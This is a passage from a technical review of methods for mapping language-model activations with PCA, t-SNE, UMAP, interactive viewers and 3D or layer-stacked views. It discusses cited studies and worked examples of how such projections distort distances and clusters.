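"Post" was the hardest case. Aligned UMAP produced several clusters, but false positive rates were high in all of the first nine layers, and false negative rates were also high in layers 6 to 9. In the distance matrices, most of the words were very similar to one another in the early layers, so the full-space clustering put nearly all of them into one large cluster, with a few outliers. As the table above shows, a few errors in such a cluster can produce very high false positive rates.

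The linguist therefore suspected that the clustering had distorted the scores, and checked the nearest-neighbour lines, which don't depend on clusters. Many words were in different clusters from their nearest neighbours, so there was a real problem. The scores were a good reason to doubt this map, but the linguist couldn't tell from them how serious the errors were.

Sevastjanova and colleagues also reproduced a known result with the word "active". In BERT's middle layers, uses before a noun ("active volcano") separated from uses after a verb ("is still active"). Only one or two words were in a different group from their nearest neighbour.

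### How far the evaluation goes

The evidence that the tool helps people is limited. The linguist worked through the three cases in a video call after a 10-minute introduction. Three visualization experts also gave feedback in interviews, and all three preferred the flows to simple lines. But nobody measured whether users reached more accurate conclusions with the tool than with ordinary scatterplots. The experts also had trouble interpreting the quality scores, which are supposed to warn users about bad maps.

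Most of the design would work for prompts. The outlines, matrices and neighbour lines only need a table of activations, and a map maker could replace the word properties with each prompt's topic, template and source. Comparing one word in many sentences resembles reading all prompts at a shared last token, since in both cases the differences must come from the context. However, the examples had at most 150 points per layer, and a distance matrix for several hundred prompts would take up a lot of the screen.

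The findings about BERT don't apply to chat models in the same way, because BERT lets each word attend to the words after it as well as those before it. The layer where BERT separates two meanings of "cell" is weak evidence of where a chat model separates two kinds of prompt.

### The same problems in five languages

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) used GPT-4 to translate the GSM8K mathematics problems and three sets of logic puzzles from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. They then recorded each prompt's last-token activation at every layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers).

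The main measurements were cosine similarities in the full space. For the same problem in two languages, the similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell towards the end. In Llama, for example, the average similarity between the English and Chinese versions of one set of puzzles was 0.58 at the first layer, 0.85 at the thirteenth and 0.36 at the last. Different problems in the same language showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest similarities in the middle. This comparison matters because a high similarity between translations would mean little if all activations were similar at those layers.

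Shao and colleagues interpret this as three stages, in which the model turns text into abstract concepts, reasons with them, and turns the result back into text. They placed the end of the first stage where the similarity curve first changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, at layer 2 in Llama and layer 3 in Qwen2, so the boundary doesn't depend on a map. The similarities show that translations become more alike in the middle layers, but they don't show that the model is reasoning there.

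In Shao and colleagues' PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots, prompts clustered by language in the early and late layers and mixed in the middle ones. They judged this mixing only by eye, but could have measured it by counting how many of each prompt's nearest neighbours in the full activation space were in another language. They also don't specify whether they fitted a separate projection for each layer, so positions on different panels may not be comparable.

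Prompts may cluster by language in the first layers only because their last tokens differ, since Chinese and Hindi sentences often end with different punctuation marks from English ones. Shao and colleagues suspect that differences in tokenization also explain why the similarities vary at the first layers. They put the answer options before the question to make the similarity patterns more pronounced, so the strength of those patterns depends partly on how they arranged the prompts.

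*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language differences more directly by subtracting, for each problem, the activation of one language version from that of the other, which cancels what the two versions have in common. Separately at each layer, it then looks for directions that these differences share and compares them with ordinary principal components and random directions. The comparison helps because a pattern that appears equally strongly along the ordinary components may just reflect the model's largest sources of variation, regardless of language.

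### Prompts that ask for short or long thinking

Some recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how two of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, represent instructions about how much to think. They made two versions of each of 200 GSM8K problems, adding a sentence that asked for "detailed" reasoning in one and "concise" reasoning in the other.

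They then made a t-SNE map of the 400 prompts at each layer. The two versions separated clearly around layer 8 in the DeepSeek model and layer 11 in the Qwen model, and mostly stayed separate through the last layer. Du and colleagues describe the separation as nearly linear and take it as a hint that a single direction represents the amount of thinking. But a t-SNE map can't show that the separation is linear, because the method can pull apart groups that no plane separates in the full space. A linear probe at each layer would be the right test, and it might also detect the difference before layer 8.

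They used the map to define where a group of "latent-control layers" begins, and a full-space method, the logit lens, to define where it ends. The logit lens applies the model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens that vector makes more likely. When they applied it to the average difference between the two versions, it gave words like "detailed" and "extensive" in one direction and "concise" and "shorter" in the other. These words were most prominent at layer 15 in the DeepSeek model and layer 22 in the Qwen model. This result is not very surprising on its own, since the prompts differed in the words "detailed" and "concise".

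Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Du and colleagues added the difference vector at layers 8 to 15 of the DeepSeek model and layers 11 to 22 of the Qwen model, at various strengths and in both directions. This reliably controlled how long the models reasoned, and it worked better than changing similar numbers of other layers. The direction therefore affects the length of the reasoning and doesn't only reflect the wording.

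Another full-space measurement makes the starting layers more plausible but doesn't confirm the exact boundary. When Du and colleagues added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to a prompt, the activations shifted consistently along the direction in the chosen layers but not in earlier ones. They measured this where the model was about to write "Wait" in its answer, whereas the map used the prompt's last token.

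### The path of a single token

*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) presents a tool that draws one token's path through the 12 layers of GPT-2. The tool uses t-SNE to place the token's activation at each layer and connects the points with a line. Users can add arcs that show which earlier tokens the token attends to, or list the vocabulary items closest to each activation. To save space, the tool displays only layers where the activation changes noticeably. Singh and Mueller advise users to interpret distances and paths only qualitatively, because t-SNE may distort them.

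One of their observations shows why this advice is needed. When they compared two continuations of a text, an earlier "of" seemed to take a different path in each, and they concluded that its activations change as the text gets longer. But in GPT-2, as in LLaMA, later text can't change an earlier token's activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. More likely, the tool reran t-SNE on different data and got a different layout. Subtracting the two sets of activations in the full space would show whether they changed, and the difference should be almost exactly zero at every layer.

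## Building the interactive view in two and three dimensions

A static scatterplot shows where the prompts lie, but not which prompts they are or why they lie there. Interactive controls help with these questions and a few others:

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| Hover or click | Which prompt is this? |
| Colour by label | What do neighbouring prompts have in common? |
| Filter | Does the pattern hold within one topic or template? |
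| Select a group in linked views | How does this group differ from the rest? |
| Layer slider | Where in the model does the pattern appear? |
| Enter a new prompt | Does the pattern hold for wording the map maker didn't choose? |

Hovering shows one prompt at a time, so it's easy to read three prompts at the edge of a cluster and name the whole cluster after them. A list of all the prompts in the selected group makes this mistake less likely.

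Colours can mislead where points overlap. If 100 orange points lie on top of 100 blue ones, the area looks orange. Embedding Atlas, an open-source viewer from Apple, blends the colours so that the result doesn't depend on which points the software draws first.

Filtering hides some points without moving the others. In the six-prompt PCA example, filtering to one topic leaves a single dot because the topic's two prompts coincide on the map. Rerunning PCA on just those two prompts places them 2 units apart. The Embedding Projector from Smilkov and colleagues has an "Isolate Points" button for this kind of analysis, which is worth trying on any cluster that looks uniform.

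Linked views show the same prompts on a map, in a table and in charts, and selecting prompts in one view selects them in the others. Suppose a user draws a loop around a cluster and the length chart shows that every prompt in it is under 60 characters long. The user can then select all prompts under 60 characters in the chart to see whether any lie outside the cluster.

A second view can also reveal errors in the map. Yan and colleagues link a UMAP map of learned features to a graph in which each node stands for a small neighbourhood in the full space. In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the full space, and the graph kept them in the same node, but UMAP distorted their proximity. A viewer for prompts could use the same design.

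A layer slider should keep the user's selection and colours when the layer changes. In the decision theory data, the gap between the group means is more than 300 times as wide at layer 63 as at layer 0. A fixed axis range therefore makes the groups at layer 0 look tiny, while a range that adapts to each layer can make the two gaps look equally wide. Either choice is fine if the viewer prints the range.

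Flipped axes are another problem for sliders. In PCA mode, the *Activation Space Viewer* orients the horizontal axis so that the EDT average is always on the right. *Activation Projection Explainer* describes no such rule for the vertical axis, so the map could turn upside down between two layers.

Prompt entry is the hardest control to build, because the viewer has to run the language model on the new prompt and then place the resulting activations on the existing map. Running a model as large as Qwen3-32B normally requires a server, whereas the other controls can work in the browser with stored coordinates.

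### Three general viewers

General viewers save the map maker from programming most of these controls. The main difference between them is whether they start from vectors, text or finished coordinates. The table describes them as their original papers do:

| | Embedding Projector | Embedding Atlas | WizMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to load for a prompt map | The activations | Finished 2D coordinates | Finished 2D coordinates |
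| Projections it can compute | PCA, t-SNE, an axis between two groups | UMAP | None |
| 3D view | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing layers | One at a time, or all in one table | Filter or colour by a layer column | Overlay groups, or use the time slider |

The Embedding Projector is the most convenient of the three for exploring activations. It computes ten principal components and lets the user plot any two or three of them, which helps when the difference of interest lies along, say, the fourth. The user can also create a contrast direction with two text searches, one for each group. Labelling the prompts "EDT" and "CDT" would therefore be enough to reproduce the horizontal axis of the decision theory map.

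Smilkov and colleagues tried this on short email phrases and found a surprisingly regular relationship between those ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks. A similar result is likely with prompts, since punctuation is often the easiest difference to find.

Users can save the Projector's state, including t-SNE coordinates, and share it as a bookmark so colleagues see the same map.

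If the user loads a file of prompts into Embedding Atlas and selects the text column, the software passes the prompts through a separate embedding model and maps that model's vectors with UMAP. The resulting map contains no information about the language model under study, though it may look convincing. To map that model's activations, the user has to compute the projection elsewhere and load the coordinates.

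The tool's strength is its linked table and charts. In the wine review demonstration, the user can filter by country and score, and the map highlights the matching reviews. The user can also export a selection to a Python notebook, which makes it easy to look up the original activations of a suspicious cluster in a prompt map and measure distances in the full space.

WizMap adds contour lines and keywords to the map. It divides the map into squares and labels each one with words that are common in its texts but rare in the other squares. These labels help readers spot confounds quickly. If one cluster's label is "benchmark" and another's is "please", the wording of the prompts may explain why the clusters are separate.

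Both WizMap and Embedding Atlas generate labels from positions on the map, so false neighbours can get the same label. *WizMap* also reports that its summaries are sensitive to the size of the squares.

WizMap's time slider highlights the papers from one year against the distribution of all years. A map maker could turn it into a layer slider by storing the layer number in the time field. Each prompt would then need one row per layer, and all layers would have to share a projection.

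Embedding Atlas can draw 4 million points at 60 frames per second, and WizMap also handles millions, but this capacity hardly matters for a few hundred prompts. Neither tool's paper includes a user study, so there is little evidence on whether the linked charts or keywords help people draw more accurate conclusions.

### Three axes from one layer

People use "three-dimensional view" for two displays. One takes all three axes from the projection at a single layer, for example the first three principal components, and shows more of that layer than a flat map does. The other takes two axes from the projection and uses the layer number as the third, which shows how a flat map changes from layer to layer.

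Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, has interactive plots of weekdays that the user can rotate. One shows activations and another shows the probabilities of the model's output tokens. A slider moves between Monday and Friday, not between layers. Rotation is useful here because weekday activations can form a loop. If the loop bends out of a flat plane, it may look like a figure of eight from some angles, and rotating it shows that the strands don't meet.

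The screen is still flat, so the user sees only a two-dimensional picture at any moment. If the camera turns by an angle θ around the vertical axis, and the view doesn't shrink distant objects, a point with horizontal position x and depth z appears at horizontal position x cos θ + z sin θ on the screen. Three points with the same height y can then differ on the screen only in their horizontal positions.

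| Point (x, y, z) | From the front (0°) | From the side (90°) | In between (45°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Q (1, 2, 6) | 1 | 6 | 4.9 |
| R (5, 2, 6) | 5 | 6 | 7.8 |

From the front, P and Q appear in the same spot, although they are 6 units apart. Turning the camera to the side separates them but makes Q and R coincide. Only the view from 45 degrees shows three dots. A screenshot from the front or the side would therefore make two points look like neighbours even though the three-dimensional projection separates them.

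The Embedding Projector suggests depth by drawing distant points smaller and fainter and by slowly rotating the view at the start. These cues help, but a cloud of separate points has no surfaces or shadows to help the user judge depth. Alternatively, the map maker can show three components in three flat plots: the first against the second, the first against the third, and the second against the third. All the information is then visible at once, though the user has to relate the plots to one another.

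### What studies of flat and three-dimensional plots found

*Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013) compares flat plots, rotatable 3D plots and matrices of flat plots. The study used 75 datasets and four projection methods, including PCA and t-SNE, which gave 816 displays. Two trained coders scored how clearly each coloured group stood apart in every display, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (nicely separated). Each coder made 5,460 ratings over about 80 hours.

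Flat plots were often good enough. When they weren't, trying another projection method in two dimensions was the most promising next step. A matrix of plots occasionally helped. Rotatable 3D plots rarely helped and often made the groups harder to see. With t-SNE, 3D plots were significantly worse overall than the better of the two flat displays.

The collection included 24 artificial datasets with entangled groups, which Sedlmair and colleagues had designed as the best possible case for 3D. Rotating the 3D view helped noticeably with some of these, but switching projection methods often worked as well or better. For example, a 2D t-SNE map separated all 15 groups in a dataset that entangled them in 15 dimensions.

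Sedlmair and colleagues used only two coders and covered many datasets because, in a pilot study with five people, the results had depended much more on the data than on the person. The two coders' scores also agreed well, even though one tended to prefer 3D plots and the other flat ones. A bigger limitation for prompt maps is that the datasets had a median of only seven dimensions. The study also didn't measure how long people took, and its claim that 3D takes more time was based on earlier research.

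Some of that research used projected data too. According to Sedlmair and colleagues, Westerman and Cribbin found that people searched at least as well in 2D as in 3D, even when the 2D map captured only 50–70% as much variance as the 3D one. In a study by Newby, people could find their way around a 3D plot but had trouble judging distances and became disoriented.

Other evidence favours 3D. Etemadpour, Monson and Linsen (2013), in *The effect of stereoscopic immersive environments on projection-based multi-dimensional data visualization*, cite work by Poco and colleagues in which 3D projections improved performance on common analysis tasks because the projections were more precise. Poco and colleagues showed the 3D plots on an ordinary screen, which may have limited the participants' performance.

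Virtual reality studies test whether a headset removes this handicap. In one experiment, 18 people looked for clusters in four displays of three-dimensional data. They did worst with a matrix of flat plots on a screen, and better with 3D plots on a screen or in a headset. However, no single flat plot could show all three dimensions of the data. For activations with thousands of dimensions, even a 3D map leaves out most of them, and a nonlinear flat map may separate the groups just as well.

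Wagner Filho, Freitas and Nedel report in *Evaluating Immersive Approaches to Multidimensional Information Visualization* that, in their first study, using a virtual reality headset reduced the effort of finding information but made people slow and often uncomfortable. They then built a version that seats users at a virtual copy of their desk, with the data within arm's reach. *VirtualDesk* (Filho, Freitas and Nedel, 2018) reports that this version did as well or better in every analytical task, with little or no extra time. Some of the earlier trouble therefore came from how people had to move through the data.

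The study closest to prompt maps is *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots* (Yang, Tompkin and colleagues, 2022). Its plots used t-SNE to project activations from the last hidden layer of two neural networks, one that answered simple questions about text and one that classified images. The points were coloured by their correct class, and 32 participants with some knowledge of machine learning estimated what percentage the network had classified correctly. They used both a monitor and a headset, and could rotate or move around the plots in some trials but not in others.

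Participants generally made fewer errors when they could move the plot, but further depth cues, such as shading, could increase errors. A third dimension, the headset and the ability to move the plot each made people slower. The flat plots were always static, so the study doesn't show how a rotatable 3D plot compares with a flat map that users can zoom and filter.

For prompt maps on an ordinary screen, it therefore makes sense to start with a flat map and try a different projection before adding a third axis. If a 3D view still seems useful, users should be able to rotate it. None of these studies tested 3D views that use the layer as the third axis.

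### Stacking the layers

A stacked view turns a series of flat maps into one three-dimensional figure:

1. Compute two coordinates for each prompt at every chosen layer, and make sure the maps share a frame, through a joint projection, fixed axes or alignment.
2. Give all the points from one layer the same height, so that each layer forms a horizontal plane.
3. Join each prompt's points with a line, in layer order.

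Publicly available code for Qwen models builds such a stack, but each point is a token from a single prompt rather than a whole prompt. The code fits UMAP to activations from every second layer, then uses `transform` to place the tokens from all layers on that map. It applies Procrustes alignment to match each layer to the one before, sets the height to the layer number and draws a line for each token. In one mode, it also draws red lines between tokens with the highest cosine similarities in the full space, which serve the same purpose as LayerFlow's nearest-neighbour lines.

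The alignment step is questionable here because the layers already share one UMAP fit. The code moves each layer's centre to that of the previous layer and then rotates the points to match. If all the tokens had moved 3 units to the right between two layers, the alignment would move them back, and their lines would run straight up. Alignment makes more sense when each layer has its own UMAP fit, because the layers then have no common frame to preserve.

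The height of a stack is also arbitrary. Suppose a prompt moves from (1, 1) on one plane to (4, 5) on the next, which is 5 units across the map. The angle of its line depends on how far apart the map maker puts the planes:

| Distance between planes | Angle of the line above horizontal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11° |
| 5 | 45° |
| 20 | 76° |

The activations are the same in all three cases, so the steepness of a line doesn't show how quickly the model changed the prompt's representation. The Qwen code makes every stack one and a half times as tall as it is wide. A model with twice as many layers would have planes half as far apart, so the same movement between neighbouring layers would produce a flatter line.

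Within one stack, users can still compare lines between the same two planes. A flatter line means more movement on the map, but with UMAP, it doesn't necessarily mean more movement in the full space. Lines between different pairs of planes are harder to compare if the layers are unevenly spaced. The decision theory data include layers 48, 56 and 63, plus the state after the final normalization. If the planes are equally far apart, the first gap covers eight layers, the second covers seven, and the last covers only a rescaling.

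The lines don't show anything the model computed. Suppose the two planes are successive layers, attention adds (4, 0) to the prompt's position, and the feed-forward part then adds (−1, 4). The prompt goes from (1, 1) to (5, 1) and then to (4, 5). The midpoint of the line from (1, 1) to (4, 5) is (2.5, 3), where the prompt never was. Lines that skip several layers can hide even larger detours. The same applies to animated layer sliders, since the frames between two layers are interpolated.

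A stack of all the decision theory data would have 7,000 points and 6,300 line segments, far too many to follow. The view could instead draw lines only for the prompts the user selects, or for the average of each group. LayerFlow places its maps side by side, so the user doesn't have to rotate a stack.

A stack looks like a flat plot from two camera angles. From directly above, the layers overlap, so a prompt that stays in the same position across layers looks like a single dot. From the side, each line shows one map coordinate at each layer. If only that coordinate matters, the map maker can plot it against layer in two dimensions.

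### One coordinate across ten layers

The *Layer Evolution Viewer* takes this approach with the decision theory prompts. At each capture point, it computes the contrast direction between the EDT and CDT answers and measures how far each activation lies along it. It then shows these numbers in three ways, which serve different purposes from a stack:

| Display | Question |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | Which scenarios separate, and at which layers? |
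| Density curves | How much do the two groups overlap at each layer? |
| Trajectories | Which prompts lag behind or change sides? |
| Stacked map | How do clusters split, merge or rearrange themselves in two dimensions? |

The heatmap has 70 rows, one per scenario, and ten columns, one per capture point. The brightness of a cell shows the average EDT position minus the average CDT position, and clicking a row brings up the scenario. A dark cell can mean either no separation or separation in the wrong direction. It can also hide disagreement within a scenario. If five pairs of answers have gaps of 6, 6, 6, −9 and −9, their average is 0. Using a different colour for negative values would distinguish wrong-direction separation from no separation, and expanding a row into its separate pairs would show the disagreement.

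The density curves are smoothed histograms, with one for EDT and one for CDT at each layer. They can show whether the groups separate because their averages move apart or because their spread changes, and whether a group has two peaks. But they don't identify individual prompts, so if two EDT prompts swapped positions between layers, the curves would stay the same.

The trajectories show this kind of change, with one line for each of the 700 activations. Hovering over a line highlights it and the line for the other answer to the same prompt. Someone could find an EDT answer that lies on the CDT side at layer 24 and crosses over by layer 40, then read the scenario to look for a reason. However, the viewer computes a new contrast direction at each layer, so a line can also cross over because the direction has changed. Repeating the plot with the same direction at every layer would help tell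 whether the activation or the direction caused the crossing.

The page treats positive values as leaning towards EDT and negative ones as leaning towards CDT. This works if the pipeline centres the activations first, as the flat viewer does. Without centring, both groups could be on the same side of zero.

The density curves also use the same horizontal scale at every layer. If the gap between the group means were 500 pixels wide at layer 63, it would be only 1.4 pixels wide at layer 0. The page describes heavy overlap in the early layers, but at this scale two completely separate groups could look like a single spike. Dividing each layer's values by the standard deviation within the groups would make the early layers readable, though it would hide how much the activations grow with depth.

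## What projection distorts and how to measure it

At most three points can all be equally far apart on a plane, and at most four in three-dimensional space. If four prompts are all equally far apart in the full space, the most even arrangement on a flat map is a square, where opposite corners are 1.41 times as far apart as neighbouring ones. The map therefore shows some pairs as closer than others when they are not.

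In high-dimensional data, hundreds of points can be almost equally far apart. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) uses the fact that independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular when there are far more dimensions than vectors. If the vectors also have similar lengths, the distances between them are nearly equal.

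A flat map can't always preserve even each prompt's nearest neighbour, because at most six points on a plane can share the same one. In higher dimensions, many more can. For example, if the average of 700 perpendicular vectors of length 1 is added as an extra point, it is the nearest neighbour of all 700, because they are only about 1 from it but 1.41 from one another.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) cite their more general result that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. Real activations aren't a random sample of all possible inputs, so this result can't be used to estimate how distorted a particular map is.

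### Shadows, curves and waves in PCA

A PCA map can shrink the distance between two prompts but never increase it. Prompts that are 5 apart on the map are at least 5 apart in the full space, but prompts that coincide on the map can be any distance apart. The typical error on a PCA map is therefore a false neighbour, a prompt that appears close to another but is far from it in the full space.

PCA can also produce shapes that suggest a process where there is none. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They proved that for long walks in very many dimensions, the k-th principal component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A two-dimensional map of such a walk therefore seems to capture most of the structure in the data, even though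 the steps are random.

The walk's coordinate along component k follows a cosine, cos(πkt/n), where t is the current step and n the number of steps. The size of the wave is proportional to 1/k. If we scale the first coordinate to run from 1 to −1, the map looks like this:

| Point in the walk | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 |
| One quarter | 0.71 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | −0.5 |
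| Three quarters | −0.71 | 0 |
| End | −1 | 0.5 |

These points lie on a parabola, so the walk appears to head steadily in one direction while a second property falls and then recovers. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the prediction.

A prompt's path through a transformer can be misread in the same way, because each layer adds a vector to the running total in the residual stream. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* describes plots of activations across layers that people had interpreted as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and fades. Adding a random vector at each layer would produce much the same plots.

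One commenter replied that these curves can still carry information. In systems that develop in stages, the commenter said, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even if this is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but hadn't finished a proof.

Another reader proposed shuffling the data to break its correlations and comparing the variance along each component before and after. This would show that successive layers are related, but a random walk would give the same result. A better baseline for a single prompt is to randomly flip the sign of the vector each layer added, sum the vectors again and rerun PCA. If the curve stays almost the same, its shape is not evidence that the layers work together. Flipping the signs keeps the size of each addition, which affects where the curve turns.

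Prompts that vary along a scale can produce the same kind of curve at a single layer. Imagine four prompts about successive decades, each sharing one active column with the next:

| Prompt | Activation | Position on the PCA map |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.97, 0.61) |
| 1960s | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.60, −0.61) |
| 1970s | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.60, −0.61) |
| 1980s | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.97, 0.61) |

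The vertical axis accounts for a third of the variance and groups the 1950s with the 1980s, although they share no active columns. The U shape comes only from the overlap between neighbouring prompts, but a viewer might look for a property that the two decades share.

Shinn described this effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), using signals that are smooth or shifted in time or space. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can produce similar wave-like components, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them means.

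### Seven tones on an emotion map

A PCA map of only a few points can capture a large share of the variance even when the data has no real structure. After centring, seven perpendicular vectors of length 1 vary equally in six directions, so each component captures a sixth of the variance and the first two capture 33%. With four such vectors the figure is 67%, and with any three vectors it is 100%.

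*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) mapped seven such vectors to study how emotional language affects Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. The model first received an impossible coding task, such as finding the sum of any list in constant time. A follow-up message took one of eight tones, including CALM, CURIOSITY, SHAME and THREAT. Usman averaged the last-token activations of the 20 responses for each tone, subtracted the CALM average from the other seven, and scaled each difference to length 1. In a PCA of these seven vectors at layer 23, the first two components held 59.5% and 16.8% of the variance, or 76.3% together.

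This is far above 33%, so the seven vectors are unlikely to be unrelated directions in a space where all directions vary equally. The shared CALM average can't explain the excess, because although it would give unrelated vectors a cosine similarity of about 0.5, centring removes that shared part and the baseline stays at 33%. However, the baseline is higher if activations at this layer vary mainly in a few dimensions. Shuffling the tone labels within each task and repeating the whole calculation would give a fairer comparison.

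The two shares are also very close to the 61% and 15% of a random walk, even though the tones have no order. So you can't tell from shares of variance what kind of structure a map contains.

Usman compared the first component with a direction from two tones labelled positive (CURIOSITY and ENCOURAGEMENT) to three labelled negative (PRESSURE, THREAT and SHAME). The cosine similarity was 0.951, and Usman suggests that the axis resembles emotional valence. But the axis could instead reflect whether the message brings the model back to the constraint in the coding task. Both positive messages and the CALM message mention the constraint, and the other five don't. Writing each tone with and without a mention of the constraint would help separate the two explanations.

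Usman's placement of CALM at the origin of the map is also questionable. Usman puts it there because every vector is a difference from CALM, but PCA centres the vectors, which moves the origin to their average. CALM belongs at the origin only if that average has no component in the plane of the map. Usman also calls CURIOSITY and URGENCY geometrically opposite, but their cosine similarity of −0.252 corresponds to an angle of 105 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to the 180 degrees of opposite vectors.

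Usman presents the map as exploratory and acknowledges that the positive and negative labels were assigned after the fact. Usman also notes that more than 20 responses per tone would make the map more stable.

### How far apart noise can look

A contrast direction can separate even randomly labelled groups, and for pure noise the size of the gap is easy to derive:

1. Suppose each group has N prompts, and every activation consists of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions. The average of one group then has a variance of 1/N in each dimension.
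2. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/N in each dimension.
3. Adding this up over all dimensions gives a squared length of about 2d/N, so the gap along the contrast direction is about √(2d/N).
4. Within each group, the values along this direction still have a standard deviation of about 1. The groups are therefore √(2d/N) standard deviations apart.

With 5,120 dimensions and 350 prompts per group, the gap between the groups is 5.4 standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between them would classify 99.7% of these prompts correctly, even though their labels are meaningless. The same cutoff would do no better than guessing on new prompts.

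Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the gap smaller. For such data, we can replace d with an effective dimension called the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here each λ is the variance within the groups along one principal component. Ten equal variances give an effective dimension of 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. The table shows the gap to expect from noise alone, in standard deviations:

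| Effective dimension | 350 prompts per group | 20 prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

A gap of 2 standard deviations would be meaningful with 350 prompts per group and an effective dimension of 50, but not with 20 prompts per group.

Estimating the effective dimension from a small sample is unreliable because the estimate can't exceed the number of prompts minus one. For pure noise in 5,120 dimensions, 700 prompts would give an estimate of about 616, and the expected gap would seem to be 1.9 instead of 5.4.

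It is safer to shuffle the labels, recompute the contrast direction and measure the gap a few hundred times. If the prompts come in matched pairs, labels should be swapped only within pairs. The noise gap is then often smaller than in the table, because anything the two prompts in a pair share cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

### What the theorems on t-SNE prove

t-SNE calculates its neighbour probabilities from squared distances. If every squared distance grows by the same amount, all the Gaussian values for a given prompt shrink by the same factor. This factor cancels when t-SNE divides by their sum, so the probabilities and the possible maps stay exactly the same.

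Bergam and colleagues use this property to show that a t-SNE map can't reveal how well separated the clusters are in the full space. They measure separation with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means excellent separation and 0 means almost none.

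Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance has this effect:

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within clusters | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Possible t-SNE maps | The same | The same |

In their general theorem, Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, there is another dataset with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and the same possible maps at every perplexity. A possible map is an arrangement of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. The new dataset may need up to n − 1 dimensions for n points, so 700 prompts would need at most 699, well below the 5,120 columns available.

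The equality is no longer exact if the user first reduces the data with PCA, as many people do. Bergam and colleagues found that even then, data with very different silhouette scores could produce similar maps.

The same property can be useful. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.01 in each of 5,000 dimensions raises every squared distance by about 100, and t-SNE still shows the original clusters. The right-hand column could therefore describe clusters that t-SNE exaggerates or clusters that it recovers from noise. The order of each point's neighbours is also the same in both columns. The map may be enough for a user who wants to know whether two groups exist, but measuring how different they are requires distances from the full space.

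Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far enough apart in the full space, which also supports using it for exploration. However, real data don't always meet these conditions, and visible clusters on a map don't prove that the data met them.

Almost identical data can also produce very different maps. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got very different layouts. They chose these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show the effect of ordinary measurement error. This sensitivity matters most when all prompts are almost equally far apart.

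A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their overall mean. As in the example of 700 perpendicular vectors, the average became the nearest neighbour of most other points. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained clear on the PCA map. The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, and the evidence for normal settings is experimental. Adding the average activation to a table to mark the centre of the map would create this kind of point, so it is better to leave averages out of the t-SNE input.

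t-SNE can have the opposite effect on outliers, placing them too close to the other points. However far an outlier lies from the rest in the full space, a t-SNE map of many points can't separate it from them by more than about 3.3 times their diameter on the map, or 3.3 map units if that diameter is less than 1 unit. In the experiments, the separation seldom exceeded a fifth of the diameter. For 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. PCA or distances in the full space are therefore better than t-SNE for finding unusual prompts.

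The theorems don't apply to UMAP, but some of its behaviour was similar in experiments. When the researchers weakened the separation between clusters in the full space, the clusters changed position on the map but looked much the same. Small changes to equidistant points again produced very different layouts. A single central point distorted the map less than with t-SNE, but several such points could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

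### Maps that change and maps that don't

Running UMAP several times with different seeds shows which patterns depend on chance. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, did this for 31 datasets at the default settings, with 1,000 runs for each dataset under 100,000 points. They aligned the maps with Procrustes and measured how much each differed from the first. Stability varied widely between datasets. For one set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

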